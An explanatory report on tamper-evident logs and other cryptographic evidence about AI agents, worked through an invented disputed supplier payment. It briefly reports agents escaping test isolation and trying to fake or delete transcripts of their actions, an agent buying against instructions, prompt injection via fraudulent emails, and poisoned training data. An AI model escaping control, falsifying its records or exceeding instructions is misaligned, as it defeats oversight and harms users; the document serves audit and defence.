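# Cryptographic logs, verifiable inference and constrained execution as evidence about AI systems

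## What would a record of an AI system have to prove?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, querying a database or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. When someone disputes one of those actions, the people involved usually look for evidence first in a log, the list of events that software records as it runs. Cryptography and computer security offer several ways to make such records harder to falsify and easier for an outsider to check, most of them older than AI agents. The general aim is called auditability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term to mean that people with the proper authority can work out what an agent decided and did, and can check that account, both during a run and after it.

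Agents already handle money, which makes disputes likely. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, whose agents can pay merchants for a user, but the user must still approve each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects this approval requirement to disappear. Agents inside companies can have wider powers. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns of agents that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments, which financial controls normally keep separate.

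### A disputed payment

In an invented case, a dental clinic pays a bookkeeping firm to handle its bills. The firm uses an AI agent that runs on a language model rented from an AI company. In March an invoice for €18,400 arrives from the clinic's usual equipment supplier. The agent reads the invoice, matches it to an order and pays the money into an account the supplier has never held. Three weeks later the supplier asks where its money is.

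The clinic says nobody there approved a new account. The bookkeeping firm produces its log, which contains a confirmation of the new account number under the clinic manager's name. The firm adds that any error in the number came from the model. The AI company replies that its model returned the supplier's correct number, so the firm's software must have swapped it.

All three may be sincere. A fraudster may have emailed new bank details to an inbox that the agent reads. *Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026) describes how that fraud works on people. The invoice and supplier are real and the amount matches the contract, but the bank account number alone has changed, after an email from the managing director's own address. The model may instead have copied the number from another supplier's invoice, or an employee of the firm may have edited the supplier's entry in the accounting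 system, and the bank statement would look the same in each case.

The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the AI system and normally holds its records, here the bookkeeping firm. The *provider* is the organisation that runs the model and returns its answers, here the AI company. An operator that runs the model itself is also the provider. The *harness* is the software that runs the agent. It calls the model, carries out the model's tool calls (requests to use another program), and usually writes the log. When the model's reply contains a request to transfer €18,400, the harness contacts the bank.

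### Six questions

Finding out what happened to the clinic's money means answering at least six questions, and a good answer to one may not help with the next.

1. Did the event occur? The bank's records can settle that €18,400 left the clinic's account and where it went. They hold nothing about what the model requested.
2. Has anyone changed the record? The manager's confirmation sits in a log that the firm controls, and someone could have added it after the supplier complained. A record has *integrity* if it has not changed since its author wrote it.
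3. Is anything missing? Suppose the agent read a fraudulent email before it paid, and the log has no entry for that email. Every entry may be genuine, yet the log lacks *completeness*, the property that it contains every relevant event.
4. Which model acted, and in what configuration? The AI company can defend "our model" only if someone can establish which version answered in March, with what instructions and settings.
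5. Who authorised the action? The manager may have approved this payment to this account, or only a general rule that the agent may pay invoices under €20,000.
6. Why did the agent do it? A fraudulent email, a copying error and an edited supplier file put the blame on different people.

The list overlaps with the five questions that *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets for an auditor. Parts of it are much older than AI. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors separate occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the books contain every event.

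People easily mistake a trace of authorisation for authorisation itself. Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm's agent emails an attachment to an outside address after a confirmation in its chat window. The mail gateway logged the delivery, but the authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, held no permission that covered it. The confirmation therefore establishes only that the agent's own interface recorded an event under somebody's account. The clinic manager's confirmation has the same weakness. An approval that names the amount and the account number, recorded in a system outside the agent's control, would be better evidence. Banks face a related gap, since they may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

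The reasons for an action are even harder to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information. These traces are useful, but they are more text from the same model, and a plausible explanation may not describe the process that led to the payment.

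Other evidence of causes depends on how much access the investigator has. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The provider has the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can link the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant can compare prompts, tool calls and policy checks, and can reach medium confidence. A regulator who has only the outputs cannot distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs.

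Even a perfect record would not determine who should bear a loss. Wagman notes that no rule yet allocates the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but departs from what the user wanted. A signed instruction can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted it well.

### Why an ordinary log settles so little

The bookkeeping firm, which may owe the clinic €18,400, wrote the log, stores it and can edit it. Ordinary application logs are text files or database tables that engineers keep mainly for finding faults, and an administrator can often change a line without leaving a trace. The clinic can discount such a log even if it doesn't suspect fraud, because it could not detect fraud if there were any.

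Agents make this worse, because the harness is often the only thing keeping a record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found this to be true of all of them. It also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost material without any tampering. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, told the model to send a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Of the 365 unaltered records the researchers checked, 33 were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader has no way to pick out those 33, because each looks orderly and complete.

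A gap of this kind could produce the invoice dispute without anyone lying. Suppose the model's first reply named the correct account, the harness rejected that reply because it contained two tool calls, and the model's next attempt named the wrong account. The AI company would be right about what its model returned, even though the firm's log contains only the wrong number and nobody had edited it.

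The clinic cannot simply rely on the provider's logs either. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest adversary it would survive. The lowest grade is the agent's own account, which would survive no adversary. The next grade is logs that the provider controls, which the agent cannot alter but the provider can. In the invoice case, the provider also has a stake in the answer.

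### What AI adds

With much conventional software, an investigator can restore the old version, feed it the same input and reproduce the mistake. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a different answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other factors that may affect a replay, including the model version, the random seed, the state of any documents the system retrieves, and updates by the provider. If the AI company reruns the invoice in April and gets the correct account number, that is weak evidence of what the system did in March. The rerun may also use the wrong input, because the context window, the full text that the model received for one request, is usually lost after the request unless someone logged it.

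The model may also have changed in the meantime. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, and the company rolled the change back within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) recount in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They argue that a model name refers to a service rather than a fixed object, because the provider can separately change the weights, prompts, filters, settings and hardware behind it. Over two months, they collected 69,600 observations of a fingerprint that OpenAI attaches to its answers, across six model names. None of the names referred to a stable configuration, not even the dated versions that customers choose to avoid changes. A new fingerprint may reflect only new serving software, but a customer cannot tell whether it does.

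Some changes are deceptive. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting substituted models, notes that a provider can route a fraction of requests to a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 resellers of access to well-known models and documented undisclosed substitution in that market. If the bookkeeping firm bought its access from such a reseller, the invoice might never have reached the AI company.

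Hidden prompts cause a similar difficulty. A system prompt is text that a provider or operator places ahead of the user's own, and the user often never sees it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. Providers can also alter prompts on purpose. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the June 2026 model card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which described limiting some requests about AI development through methods such as prompt modification that would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic reversed that choice within days. The bookkeeping firm's copy of what it sent is therefore an incomplete record of what the model received.

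Finally, an agent's actions spread over many systems. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. In the clinic's case, the mailbox, accounting system, model and bank may each label the same payment differently. More records would not help much unless they shared an identifier.

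### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most of the remedies rest on a few cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing one digit in the invoice file changes the fingerprint completely, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is infeasible. If the clinic keeps the hash of the invoice it received in March, it can check in April whether the file the firm produces is the same one. It matters that the clinic holds the hash, because a firm that kept both file and hash could alter the file and compute a new hash to match.

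A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the manager had signed an approval containing the account number, the firm could not have changed the number without invalidating the signature. But a signature shows only which key was used, so anyone who stole the manager's key could also produce valid signatures.

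A *commitment* is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can swap the data later. The AI company could publish a hash of its model's weights in January and keep the weights secret. If it later showed an auditor different weights, their hash would not match the published one.

An engineer can use these tools to make a log *tamper-evident*, meaning that others can detect later changes but not prevent them. Suppose the firm sends the clinic a hash of its entire log every evening. An employee can still add a confirmation to the March entries in April, but the altered log will no longer match the hashes the clinic received in March.

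A cryptographic log can show that an entry hasn't changed since it was written, but not that the entry was true or complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification service that computed fingerprints of public web pages with a tool that read at most 8,388,608 bytes per page. For 74 addresses, the tool stopped at exactly that limit. Those fingerprints were correct for the bytes read, and the service could have signed them, but they may have covered only the beginning of each page.

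### Three families of tools, and a plan for using them

Cryptographic audit logs link records with hashes, in chains or in branching structures called Merkle trees, so that later edits can be detected. They mainly provide evidence about whether anyone has changed the record.

*Verifiable inference* is any method that lets others check that an output came from the stated model and input. The methods range from zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about the hidden data, to checks that need less computation but catch only some substitutions.

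Constrained execution limits what a program can do, or what others can do to it, and can leave a record of the run. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. A sandbox restricts what a program can access and can record each attempt to access anything else.

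In *evidentiary design*, the parties decide in advance which claims they must be able to prove, which records would settle them, and who writes and keeps those records. The clinic and the bookkeeping firm could have agreed in January that no payment goes to a new account without the manager's signature over the account number, and that both sides keep a copy of each approval. The firm could not forge the signature, and it would still have its own copy of an approval if the clinic deleted the other. If the firm then had no signed approval for the account it paid, the confirmation in its own log would be very weak evidence.

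## How do cryptographic audit logs make tampering visible?

A hash of the bookkeeping firm's whole log, taken in the evening, would let the clinic detect later edits. However, to prove anything about one entry, the firm would have to hand over the entire log, including its other customers' entries, and a mismatch wouldn't show which entry had changed. Cryptographic audit logs also use hashes to reveal edits, but without these drawbacks.

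### Linking entries in a chain

In a *hash chain*, the logging software computes a hash for each new entry from the entry's own text and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A common choice for H is SHA-256, which always outputs 32 bytes. The first entry has no predecessor, so designers set h₀ to a fixed value, such as all zeros.

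Suppose the firm's log held four entries on the day of the disputed payment. In April, an employee changes entry 2 to make it look as if the manager had confirmed the new account. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| i | Entry | hᵢ in March | hᵢ recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice for €18,400 | 5b1f | 5b1f |
| 2 | Manager has not confirmed new account (edited to: has confirmed) | c07a | 19e4 |
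| 3 | Agent requests transfer to new account | 82d6 | f3b0 |
| 4 | Bank accepts transfer | 3e95 | 7a2c |

If the employee changes only the text, anyone who recomputes h₂ gets 19e4, while the log still has c07a. If the employee replaces c07a as well, the check fails one line later, because 82d6 was computed from the old h₂. To pass the check, the employee has to replace every hash from entry 2 onwards, and the chain then ends in 7a2c instead of 3e95. Removing entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 breaks the chain in the same way. Removing the fourth entry from the end doesn't break the chain, because the first three entries form a valid chain without it.

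In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a prototype logger for AI agents by editing or deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event, which had no successor. The simulated attacker evidently did not recompute the other hashes, since doing so would have hidden the change at all ten positions.

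The software also has to hash the same bytes each time. One program may write an amount as 18400 and another as 18400.0, and the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats a fixed format for each event as a security requirement.

### A copy of the last hash in someone else's hands

The firm itself can still edit an entry and recompute the whole chain. Signing the last hash adds little if the firm holds the signing key, because it can sign the new hash as easily as the original. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes his gateway, which permits or refuses an agent's tool calls and records each decision in a hash chain. He acknowledges that someone with full rights over its database could rewrite the entire table, and that only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would reveal the change.

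Such a copy is normally a *checkpoint*, a signed statement of the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. On the evening of the payment, the firm sends the clinic a checkpoint giving four entries and the hash 3e95. The log the firm produces in April has four entries but ends in 7a2c, so the clinic knows that something changed after that evening. The clinic needed to keep only the checkpoint, which is no longer than a short email. It can also use the entry count to detect whether entries have been removed from the end of the log.

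The firm's signature matters when a third party has to judge a dispute, because without it the firm could say that the clinic made up the value 3e95. The firm must also be the only one able to produce it. In aiAuthZ, users authenticate their messages with a secret key that the gateway also holds. Kodathala points out that the gateway could therefore have produced any of the authentication tags itself, so a third party who distrusts the operator has no reason to accept them.

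A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it, and only from changes made after it is sent. If the firm sends one at 6:00 every evening, an employee can rewrite that afternoon's entries at 5:55 without leaving a trace. A checkpoint also cannot restore deleted entries, so if the firm deletes the log, the clinic can prove that four entries existed but not what was in them.

### Keys that the logging machine erases

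In the 1990s, many machines that kept logs could contact a trusted computer only occasionally, and an intruder might take over a logging machine between contacts. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this problem in a 1997 technical report on forward integrity, their term for the property that someone who breaks in today cannot alter yesterday's entries undetected. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) later gave constructions with security proofs. Schneier and Kelsey presented the best-known practical design in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) and again in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

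The machine starts with a secret key A₁, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. In slightly simplified form, it then does the following for each entry:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain and obtains hᵢ.
2. It uses the current key Aᵢ to compute an authentication tag for hᵢ. Only someone who has Aᵢ can produce or check this tag.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ).
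4. It erases Aᵢ for good.

An intruder who takes over after the fourth entry finds A₅ on the machine. To alter entry 2, he would need A₂ to make a new tag, but he cannot run the hash function backwards from A₅ to get it. He can still delete entries, but he cannot produce valid replacements. The trusted computer can derive every key from A₁ and will detect the gap at the next contact. When the machine closes the log, it writes a final entry and erases the last key, so nobody can later cut off the end and close the log at an earlier point.

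Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder who controls the machine can make it log whatever he wants, and that no cryptographic method can prevent him from deleting entries. They also noted that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to the trusted computer doesn't need the scheme, since it can send each entry there immediately.

An AI agent may itself be the intruder. In 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around their isolation and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and, according to Brömme, documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete transcripts of their actions. Erased keys would help against an agent that gains control of the logging machine at noon and tries to change the morning's entries.

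They would not protect the clinic from the firm. The firm sets up the machine and could keep a private copy of A₁, which would let it recompute every later key and forge any tag. Forward integrity assumes that the log's owner is honest until the break-in.

### Proofs about one entry among a million

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) does not assume that the logger can be trusted at any time. Instead, outsiders check the logger by requiring it to provide proofs. A plain hash chain makes this slow, because checking an old entry against today's checkpoint means recomputing every link in between, so the paper uses a tree.

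A *Merkle tree* hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. For the firm's four entries:

- a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)
- p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(p ‖ q)

Changing any entry changes the root, so a checkpoint can contain the root instead of the last link of a chain. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm gives the clinic the entry's text and two hashes, a and q. The clinic hashes the text to get b, hashes a and b together to get p, hashes p and q together to get the root, and compares the result with the root in its checkpoint. This is an *inclusion proof*. The clinic never sees the other entries, so the firm can keep its other customers' business private. If an entry is short and easy to guess, the firm must mix in random data before hashing it, or a reader could hash likely texts until one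 matched.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, which takes 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Crosby and Wallach tested their prototype on 80 million system events. A classic hash chain could have required an 800 MB trace to prove that one event was in the log, while their proof took 3 KB. The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 when it did not have to compute the signatures itself.

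The tree also allows a short proof that a log has only grown. Suppose the clinic holds a checkpoint with the root R₄ for four entries, and the firm later issues one with the root R₈ for eight. Entries 5 to 8 form a smaller tree with root s, and if the first four entries are unchanged, R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ s). The firm sends s, and the clinic hashes R₄ and s together and checks that the result equals R₈. If the firm had altered entry 2 after the first checkpoint, it could not find a value of s that passed this check. When the sizes line up less neatly, as when a log grows from three entries to seven, the firm has to send a few more hashes. Such a *consistency proof* shows that the later log still contains every earlier entry, unchanged and in the same order.

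These proofs have had their largest test on the web. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has issued a certificate linking the site to a cryptographic key, but a careless or compromised authority can issue one to an impostor. Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, places certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where a site's owner can look for ones they never requested. The log's operator gives each submitter a signed promise to include the certificate. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has such a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to produce one is evidence that the operator has misbehaved. The clinic could ask for a similar signed receipt for every approval or refusal its manager enters. If the firm then dropped a refusal from the log, the clinic would still have proof that the entry had been accepted.

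Cryptographic audit logs expose tampering only if somebody checks them. Crosby and Wallach observe that a logger who knows nobody will audit a particular checkpoint can tamper with the entries it covers without being caught.

### Two versions of the same log

A consistency proof protects someone who holds an earlier checkpoint of the same log, but the firm could keep two logs. It could show the clinic a log in which the manager never confirmed the account, and show its insurer another in which she did. Cryptographers call this *equivocation*, or a split view. Both logs would have valid hashes and correctly signed checkpoints. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created forked logs in their prototype, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree detected any of them, because each fork was internally consistent.

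The clinic and the insurer can detect the fraud by comparing their checkpoints. If two checkpoints signed by the firm have the same number of entries but different roots, they prove misconduct, since only the firm could have signed both. If the numbers of entries differ, the clinic and the insurer can ask the firm for a consistency proof, which it will be unable to give. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each new checkpoint on to auditors at once, for instance through a gossip protocol, in which participants keep exchanging what they have received.

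Gossip fails when a victim cannot reach other readers or doesn't know they exist. The alternative is to have outside parties, called *witnesses*, sign a checkpoint before anyone relies on it. A witness remembers the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and countersigns only if the proof is valid. In the specification *tlog cosignature*, a checkpoint has three lines, giving the log's name, the number of entries and the root, followed by the signatures of the log and its witnesses. A reader who finds enough witness signatures can rule out a split view without contacting anyone.

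If a log has M witnesses and readers require N signatures, any two groups of N witnesses share at least 2N − M members. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions, so a split view requires every shared member to cheat. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. Requiring four signatures raises that to three dishonest witnesses, but then two offline witnesses would hold up the log. Requiring only two would not prevent a split view even if every witness were honest, because two separate pairs could each sign a different version.

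Witnesses do not read the entries. *Can I get a witness network*, from transparency.dev, explains that a witness for a log of device software cannot judge whether the software is legitimate, so other checkers must. If the bookkeeping firm had written a false confirmation into its log in March, before the next checkpoint, every witness would have countersigned that checkpoint. Because witnesses do not read the entries, one witness can serve many unrelated logs.

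In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey proposed a related scheme in which machines regularly record one another's latest hashes in their own logs. If someone rewrites one log, it no longer matches the hashes stored in the others.

### Timestamps and blockchains

The clinic and the firm may prefer to have a neutral third party date the checkpoint. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described practical ways to timestamp digital documents in 1991, and a 2001 internet standard, RFC 3161, defines a common format. The firm sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it without seeing the log.

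A timestamp from March proves that the log existed in that form no later than March. It doesn't show when the logged events took place or whether they took place. It also doesn't prevent equivocation, because the authority signs whatever hash it receives. The firm could obtain March timestamps for two versions of its log and decide in April which one to produce.

*Anchoring* means publishing a checkpoint's hash somewhere outside the operator's control, so that everyone can read the same value. Operators often use a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and no single one can rewrite. But readers need to know where the operator publishes, because otherwise it could anchor two logs under two names. In Agent Flight Recorder, the operator announces its ledger identity in advance. If two anchors under that identity cover the same stretch of the log, the earlier one counts and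 the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

Brömme warns that the ledger's order may not match the order in which events happened. When several agents anchor events at once, fees, batching and network delays influence which is recorded first, so the log needs its own sequence numbers. He also notes that a compromised logger can suppress what happened and anchor a harmless substitute, whose hash will still verify.

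Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the mechanisms they compared, only a blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. This overstates the independence a little, because by their own description the parties still need to know the operator's ledger identity, and someone still has to store and disclose the entries, since the ledger contains only hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties that can agree in advance on an auditor. The clinic and the firm already have a contract, and emailing a signed checkpoint each evening would cost them almost nothing.

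### Two designs for AI systems, and their cost

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these techniques. It intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks that ran
- any human approval
- the command that was executed
- its effects
- the documents and outputs that fed into it
- the versions of the code involved
- any other agent that delegated the task

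The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces differ between models and providers may forbid logging them. It links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, normally of 100. For each batch, it builds a Merkle tree, computes a 32-byte hash from the tree's root and the previous batch's hash, and publishes that hash on a blockchain. A missing batch therefore leaves a visible gap. The recorder is explicitly not meant to guarantee a complete record, so an action that never passes through it leaves no entry.

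Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead on a single Apple computer, with 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes of storage per event. Plain text logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes on the same events, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper describes the whole 47.6 microseconds as added delay. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the software had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Five recorded runs of SWE-agent, the coding harness, showed a similar pattern, though they contained only 38 events. These delays matter little to an agent, whose calls to a model usually take a second or more.

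The cost of anchoring depends on how long a stretch of the log the operator is willing to leave exposed. The prices below are for 100,000 events at one event per second. The researchers estimated them by measuring the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network and assuming typical fees. The cheaper column is for a secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk.

| Events per batch | Time exposed before anchoring | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary network |
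|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

With blockchain anchoring, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in the tests, with no false alarms. The researchers did not compare anchoring with signed checkpoints or a timestamping service, so the results don't show that the blockchain was necessary.

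Some of the practical benefit comes from recording events in a structured form rather than from cryptography. In one staged incident, the researchers searched for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of which was right, while a search of the structured events returned only the right one. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so the advantage would probably be smaller in real investigations.

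*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) addresses the risk that the length of a log record can reveal what it describes. In a clinical trial, for example, a scan produces a longer record than a yes-or-no answer. Kao's software therefore turns every event into the same number of hashes, for example one each for the input, the output, the model version and the policy in force, and signs the set. In his experience, eight to twelve hashes are often enough. Twelve SHA-256 hashes with a 64-byte signature take up 448 bytes, whether the event was a single word or a full scan. The signed sets can be entries in a hash chain or a Merkle tree.

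A Rust prototype, tested with synthetic events on a 16-core server, took 28.4 microseconds to produce one item on a single core, or about 35,000 items a second. Using all 16 cores, it produced about 280,000 a second. Checking items in large batches took 6.1 microseconds each on the processor and 2.5 on a graphics card. The operator still has to store the original events elsewhere, because a checker needs them to recompute the hashes.

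Kao also proves that nobody can feasibly find two different histories whose chains end in the same hash. He calls this property non-equivocation, which can mislead readers because the theorem does not rule out a firm keeping two logs with different final hashes and signing both. Exposing that still takes a witness, or two readers who compare their checkpoints.

### Erasing content while the chain still verifies

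Personal data is hard to delete from a tamper-evident log. The supplier's invoice may name an employee who later asks the firm to delete her details, but removing the entry would break the chain for every entry after it.

*Crypto-erasure* avoids this by storing the content encrypted outside the chain, which contains only a hash of it. To erase the content, the operator destroys the decryption key or the encrypted data. The chain still verifies because the hash remains and later links depend only on it.

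In Kodathala's aiAuthZ, each row of the log contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash, the decision, a hash of the content, and the encrypted content. The row's hash covers the content hash and the decision but not the encrypted content. When a row passes its retention date, a redaction pass empties the encrypted fields, marks the row as redacted, and records the redaction in a new entry in the chain. It never deletes the row. An auditor can still confirm that the gateway refused a particular call on a particular day, but can no longer read the message behind it.

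Whether the erasure is complete depends on backups and keys, which are outside the chain. The redaction pass removes encrypted data, but the gateway keeps the master key that protects the remaining rows, so anyone with that key could still read a backup made before the redaction. Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each event from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives, because the software can recompute the event's key. Similarly, anyone with the master secret can recompute a destroyed batch key.

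The remaining digest can also reveal an easily guessed message, such as "yes", unless the software mixed in a random value before hashing and the operator erases that value along with the content. Neither system's designers fully answer whether these measures meet a legal duty to erase personal data.

Erasure can also remove evidence. If the firm's retention period ran out before the supplier complained, the text of the manager's answer would be gone, but the chain would still pass verification. If the clinic had kept its own copy of the message and any random value that went into the digest, it could prove what the erased entry had said by hashing the two together and showing that the result matches the digest in the firm's log.

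## Can a log show that nothing was left out?

Hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses protect an entry only after it is in the log. Crosby and Wallach's inclusion and consistency proofs do not cover an event that was never logged. If the bookkeeping firm's agent read a fraudulent email in March and the harness wrote no entry for it, the log would still match every checkpoint the clinic holds.

### Two histories that leave the same log

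Suppose the firm claims that in March its agent paid only accounts the clinic's manager had approved. The only evidence is the firm's own log, signed and hash-chained, with a checkpoint sent to the clinic every evening. The log contains two payments, a and b, each with a genuine approval. At least two histories of the agent's payments are consistent with this log.

| | What the agent paid | What the manager approved | What the log contains |
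|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a and b | a and b | a and b |
| History 2 | a, b and c | a and b | a and b |

In History 2, the harness wrote nothing about payment c. The firm's claim is true in History 1 and false in History 2, but the entries, hashes and signatures are identical. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so the only safe verdict is that the log is not enough to tell whether the claim is true.

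Zhao turns this into a short proof. A decision rule reads some records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If a sound rule reads the same records in two possible histories, and the claim is true in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both (Lemma 1).

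Corollary 1 applies the lemma to omissions. If, in every possible history, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record that the rule uses, then a sound rule can never return "supported". For any history in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent also takes a forbidden action and the firm leaves it out of its log. The claim is false in the second history, but the rule's inputs are the same in both, so the lemma applies. Signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the firm's entries cannot help, because the omitted action changes none of them (Corollary 3).

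The proof assumes that the audited party (here, the firm and its agent) may leave actions out of its log but never records one that didn't happen. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as a bank, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge that record. Corollary 1 also doesn't apply if every forbidden action would have to appear in an independent record. For instance, payment c would appear on the clinic's bank statement, so an auditor who reads the statement can tell the two histories apart. But when the agent reads an email, there is no independent record unless the mail server keeps one.

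Soundness is a strict standard because a sound rule can never be wrong. The clinic might reasonably believe an honest firm's log without proof that it is complete, but only by trusting the firm, and the two sides lack that trust in a dispute.

### Refuting a claim takes less evidence

A single payment can be enough to refute the firm's claim, even if the clinic knows nothing about the agent's other payments. Suppose the bank statement shows the €18,400 transfer, and a separate approval system, which the firm cannot alter, holds no approval for that account. If the approval system's records for the period are complete, "contradicted" is correct in every history that fits the evidence (Zhao's Proposition 1).

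To support the claim, someone would have to match every payment in March to an approval and rule out payments by other routes, such as a company card. Zhao's corollaries give only necessary conditions for support, and he notes that sufficient evidence would need more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

Refutation also requires a complete record, but of approvals rather than payments. If the approval system lost a day of data, the missing approval might have been in it, so the lack of a match would not prove that the payment was unapproved.

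The assumption that the audited party never records an action that didn't happen can fail even when that party is honest. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 public records of agents that changed flight bookings for simulated customers. To grade a run, the benchmark's software replayed the correct actions through the same function the agent had used, and that function added them to the agent's list of actions. Liu found these replayed actions in 68% of the records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but its record contained the entire correct sequence. He found the error by comparing the records with lower-level logs, and the leaderboard's maintainers confirmed it.

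Without this assumption, the claim is no easier to support, because even more histories fit the same log. It is also harder to refute, because an entry in the firm's log no longer proves that the agent acted. Evidence of the violation then has to come from an independent record, such as the bank's.

A genuine entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues measure separately whether an action appears in a record and whether enough detail survives to reconstruct it. If the firm's log includes a query to the supplier database but omits the answer, a reader can see that the query was made but can't tell which account number the agent received.

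### Sixteen frameworks and 28 falsified runs

*Hearsay* (Dai et al., last revised 19 November 2026) tested these limits by auditing sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It found no tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written. Three frameworks kept a durable audit log, but it was useful only to a reader who trusted the harness. Fourteen either kept no lasting records of their sessions or rewrote or deleted those records in normal operation.

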